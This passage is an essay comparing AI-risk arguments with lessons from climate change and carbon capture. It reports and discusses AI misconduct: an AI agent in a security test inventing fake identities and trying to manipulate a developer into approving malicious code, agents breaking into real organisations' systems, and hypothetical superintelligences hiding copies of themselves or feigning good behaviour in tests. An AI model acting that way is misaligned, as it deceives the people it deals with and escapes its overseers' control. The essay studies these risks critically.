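The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer is simply not to build such a machine. Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI could kill many people, though he was mainly worried about misuse.

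Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. They are more hopeful about preventing a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate to stop anyone from building it. Developers have often failed to predict what their models would be able to do. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, none of the leading companies paused.

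The argument also assumes that people who have an opportunity to act will take it. A smoker has thousands of opportunities to quit and may still die of lung cancer. If people had a 50% chance of missing each of five checkpoints independently, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time. But a single mistaken belief, such as that the system is harmless, could make them miss all five.

However, Swoboda and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the period in between. Systems that can cause trouble but can't hide it will probably exist before anyone builds a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes a security test with unusually few restrictions, in which an Anthropic agent invented fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. The AI Security Institute made this public, and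 no harm is known to have resulted. We would expect to see warnings like this if there are going to be real checkpoints.

Promises have not always been a good guide to what companies do. Companies did not build most of the carbon capture plants they promised. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Later that year, it paused some of its training anyway, as did OpenAI, after AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems.

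Swoboda and colleagues took the failure of the 2023 letter as a sign that companies wouldn't act responsibly when the stakes were highest. The pauses in 2026 weaken that inference, but a company loses much less by pausing part of a training programme after an accident than by giving up a profitable model while rivals carry on. A pause would be useful as a checkpoint only if it included every company that could build the dangerous system.

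### If AI spreads like other technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have more time. In a guide to their views in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, not when researchers develop it. In a set of slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers create a new ability, companies turn it into products, a few people start using them, and society gradually adapts. Adaptation can take decades. Air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on technology from the mid-twentieth century.

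Solar power supports the point about adaptation, since very cheap panels haven't yet brought global emissions down. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without fully aligning them, and that this isn't especially hard. But they don't claim everything will turn out well. They compare AI to electricity, expect some of its effects to surprise everyone, and describe their view as partly a recommendation about how to treat AI.

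Slow adoption offers less protection against criminals because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They want governments to prepare, for example by strengthening the defences of hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against attacks whether or not AI was involved. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of coordinated, ordinary policymaking, so their solution depends on institutions doing better than they have so far.

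The 2026 incidents are also a problem for their view, because AI models reached real computer systems during testing, before companies had released the models. Better isolation might prevent such incidents, but they show that a system can do harm before it becomes a product.

The main dispute is about what happens when AI systems can improve themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as slow institutions. Both sides explain their positions in a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

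Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself already looks dated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that leading models are now helping to develop their successors. That falls short of AI taking over the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument could still be right even if AI speeds up AI research enormously. A better test is whether changes outside the laboratories speed up too. If AI research becomes ten times faster but hospitals and factories change at the usual pace, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about adoption, though that wouldn't tell us whether the systems inside the laboratories are under control.

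### If superintelligence is an exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but they deny being pessimists in general. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, they say they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about the worst climate scenarios. They consider superintelligence an exception because other technologies don't think for themselves, plan escapes or invent still more powerful technologies.

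This makes it less likely that they are simply pessimists, but whether they are right depends on their argument. They say that an AI system could end up with any of a huge range of goals, that most of these would leave no room for people, and that developers have very little control over which goals it gets. They compare hopeful stories about superintelligence to a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone can invent a story with that ending, but the outcome is too specific to expect unless something is steering events towards it.

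But a good outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be likely if people aim for it. Most ways of combining steel and concrete don't make a working bridge, yet most bridges stand because engineers know what they want and have learned from earlier collapses. Developers are aiming for AI that treats people well, so the disagreement is about how reliably they can achieve that and whether they can learn from failures before one is fatal.

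Chen and colleagues' results are some evidence against the claim that developers have very little control, since training changed how models behaved even in situations it hadn't covered. But those models were less capable than people, who could check the results. A superintelligent system might behave well in tests because doing so serves its own goals. The experiment is some reason to doubt that disaster is almost certain, but it isn't enough to show that disaster is unlikely.

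Yudkowsky and Soares add that even someone who puts the chance of disaster at 50% has more than enough reason to support a strong international response. Much lower estimates also justify such a response, so supporting it doesn't require accepting their more extreme conclusion. They do, however, think people can stop AI development in time.

### Are AI sceptics like climate deniers?

Yampolskiy compares people who dismiss AI risk with those who deny climate change. He points out that tobacco companies claimed for years that cigarettes were safe and that oil companies rejected concerns about warming despite knowing better. People whose salaries and shares depend on AI have a similar reason to play down its dangers. He also says that optimism bias may affect AI researchers and that many critics haven't read the research they reject.

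The comparison is fair as a warning about conflicts of interest, and it fits people who deny harms that AI has already caused. But Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as contradicting a scientific consensus, and the consensus he has in mind is largely among AI safety researchers. That field attracts people who are already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who can test their views against measured temperatures.

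Yampolskiy partly concedes this, saying that "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist. Most of the dispute about extinction concerns such systems. Unlike a climate denier, who has to explain away warming that has already happened, an AI sceptic may only doubt a prediction.

The comparison with oil companies is also imperfect because some AI companies warn the public about their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, says that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. A company can also have selfish reasons for such a warning, such as making its technology sound powerful. Safety researchers' careers and reputations may also depend on the danger being real. We learn little by comparing motives,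 so both sides have to defend their arguments.

Yampolskiy does go on to answer the sceptics' arguments, and he describes the sceptics as intelligent and ethical. Some of them think superintelligence is too far off to worry about, and he replies that making it safe might take even longer. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on calling anyone a denier.

### Could AI solve climate change?

Some people expect advanced AI to fix the climate. In October 2024, Schmidt told a conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. A month earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that AI would eventually make achievements such as fixing the climate commonplace.

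AI's effect on the climate depends more on what people do with it than on the electricity it uses. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use nearly 3% by 2030. It expected their electricity use to cause about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. Widespread use of existing AI tools, for instance to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could prevent about 1.4 billion tonnes that year.

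On these figures, AI could do considerably more good than harm to the climate. But 1.4 billion tonnes is only about 5% of energy-related emissions, and the agency warned that nothing was happening to ensure such wide adoption of the tools. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so both the emissions and the savings could be larger.

Schmidt's bet presumably depends on future AI making much bigger discoveries, such as a very cheap way to remove carbon dioxide. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI invents what we need by 2040, an 80% chance that an AI capable of this stays under control, and a 50% chance that, if both happen, countries build enough of the invention in time. With these made-up numbers, the chance that all three happen is 28%, so someone could be quite hopeful about each step and still have a poor reason to rely on the whole plan.

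The last step may be the hardest. Countries could already install solar panels, heat pumps and batteries much faster than they do, and a new invention would still need factories, permits and buyers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly, it won't transform the energy system quickly either.

Schmidt also offers a false choice, because countries can use AI to look for better technology while they cut emissions with what they have. They will have spent some money unnecessarily if AI produces a breakthrough, but they will have much less carbon dioxide to deal with if it doesn't.

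### Which lessons carry over?

One lesson from climate change is not to count on a remedy before anyone has shown that it works at the necessary scale. This applies even more strongly to AI, because people may have no second chance and may not notice that the remedy has failed. A developer who expects AI to solve alignment should have a plan that is safe even if it doesn't, and decide beforehand what evidence would change the plan.

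Progress also depends on whether anyone will pay for it. Solar panels became cheap because people bought them when they were expensive, while carbon capture has few natural customers. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't lie to them, so companies have a reason to fix that fault, but they have much less reason to fund research into faults that nobody has seen yet. That research may depend on governments funding or requiring it, as equipment that cleans coal smoke did.

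Researchers should also record failures as carefully as successes. Kazlou and colleagues could calculate how often carbon capture projects failed because they counted plants that companies never built. Chen and colleagues had Claude write up every method before it saw the score, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. If AI developers wrote up each of their safety methods before seeing how it performed, and published every write-up and result, outsiders could work out how often promising methods succeed.

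The failure rates of climate technologies don't apply to AI. Companies never built 88% of planned carbon capture capacity, but that doesn't help us estimate the chance of solving alignment, and neither does the success of solar power. The assumption that partial progress helps is also less reliable for AI. Preventing a tenth of a degree of warming always does some good, but making four of five dangerous AI systems safe may not be enough.

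The experiments on moral hazard also have limited relevance to AI, because they tested whether ordinary people would donate, cut their own emissions or support a tax. The public can influence AI through votes and purchases, but a few hundred people in companies and governments make most of the decisions about how to build it. Researchers have hardly studied whether those people become less careful when they expect a technical fix. They could start by asking developers how likely their own company's safety plans and their rivals' plans are to work, then comparing the answers with what happens.
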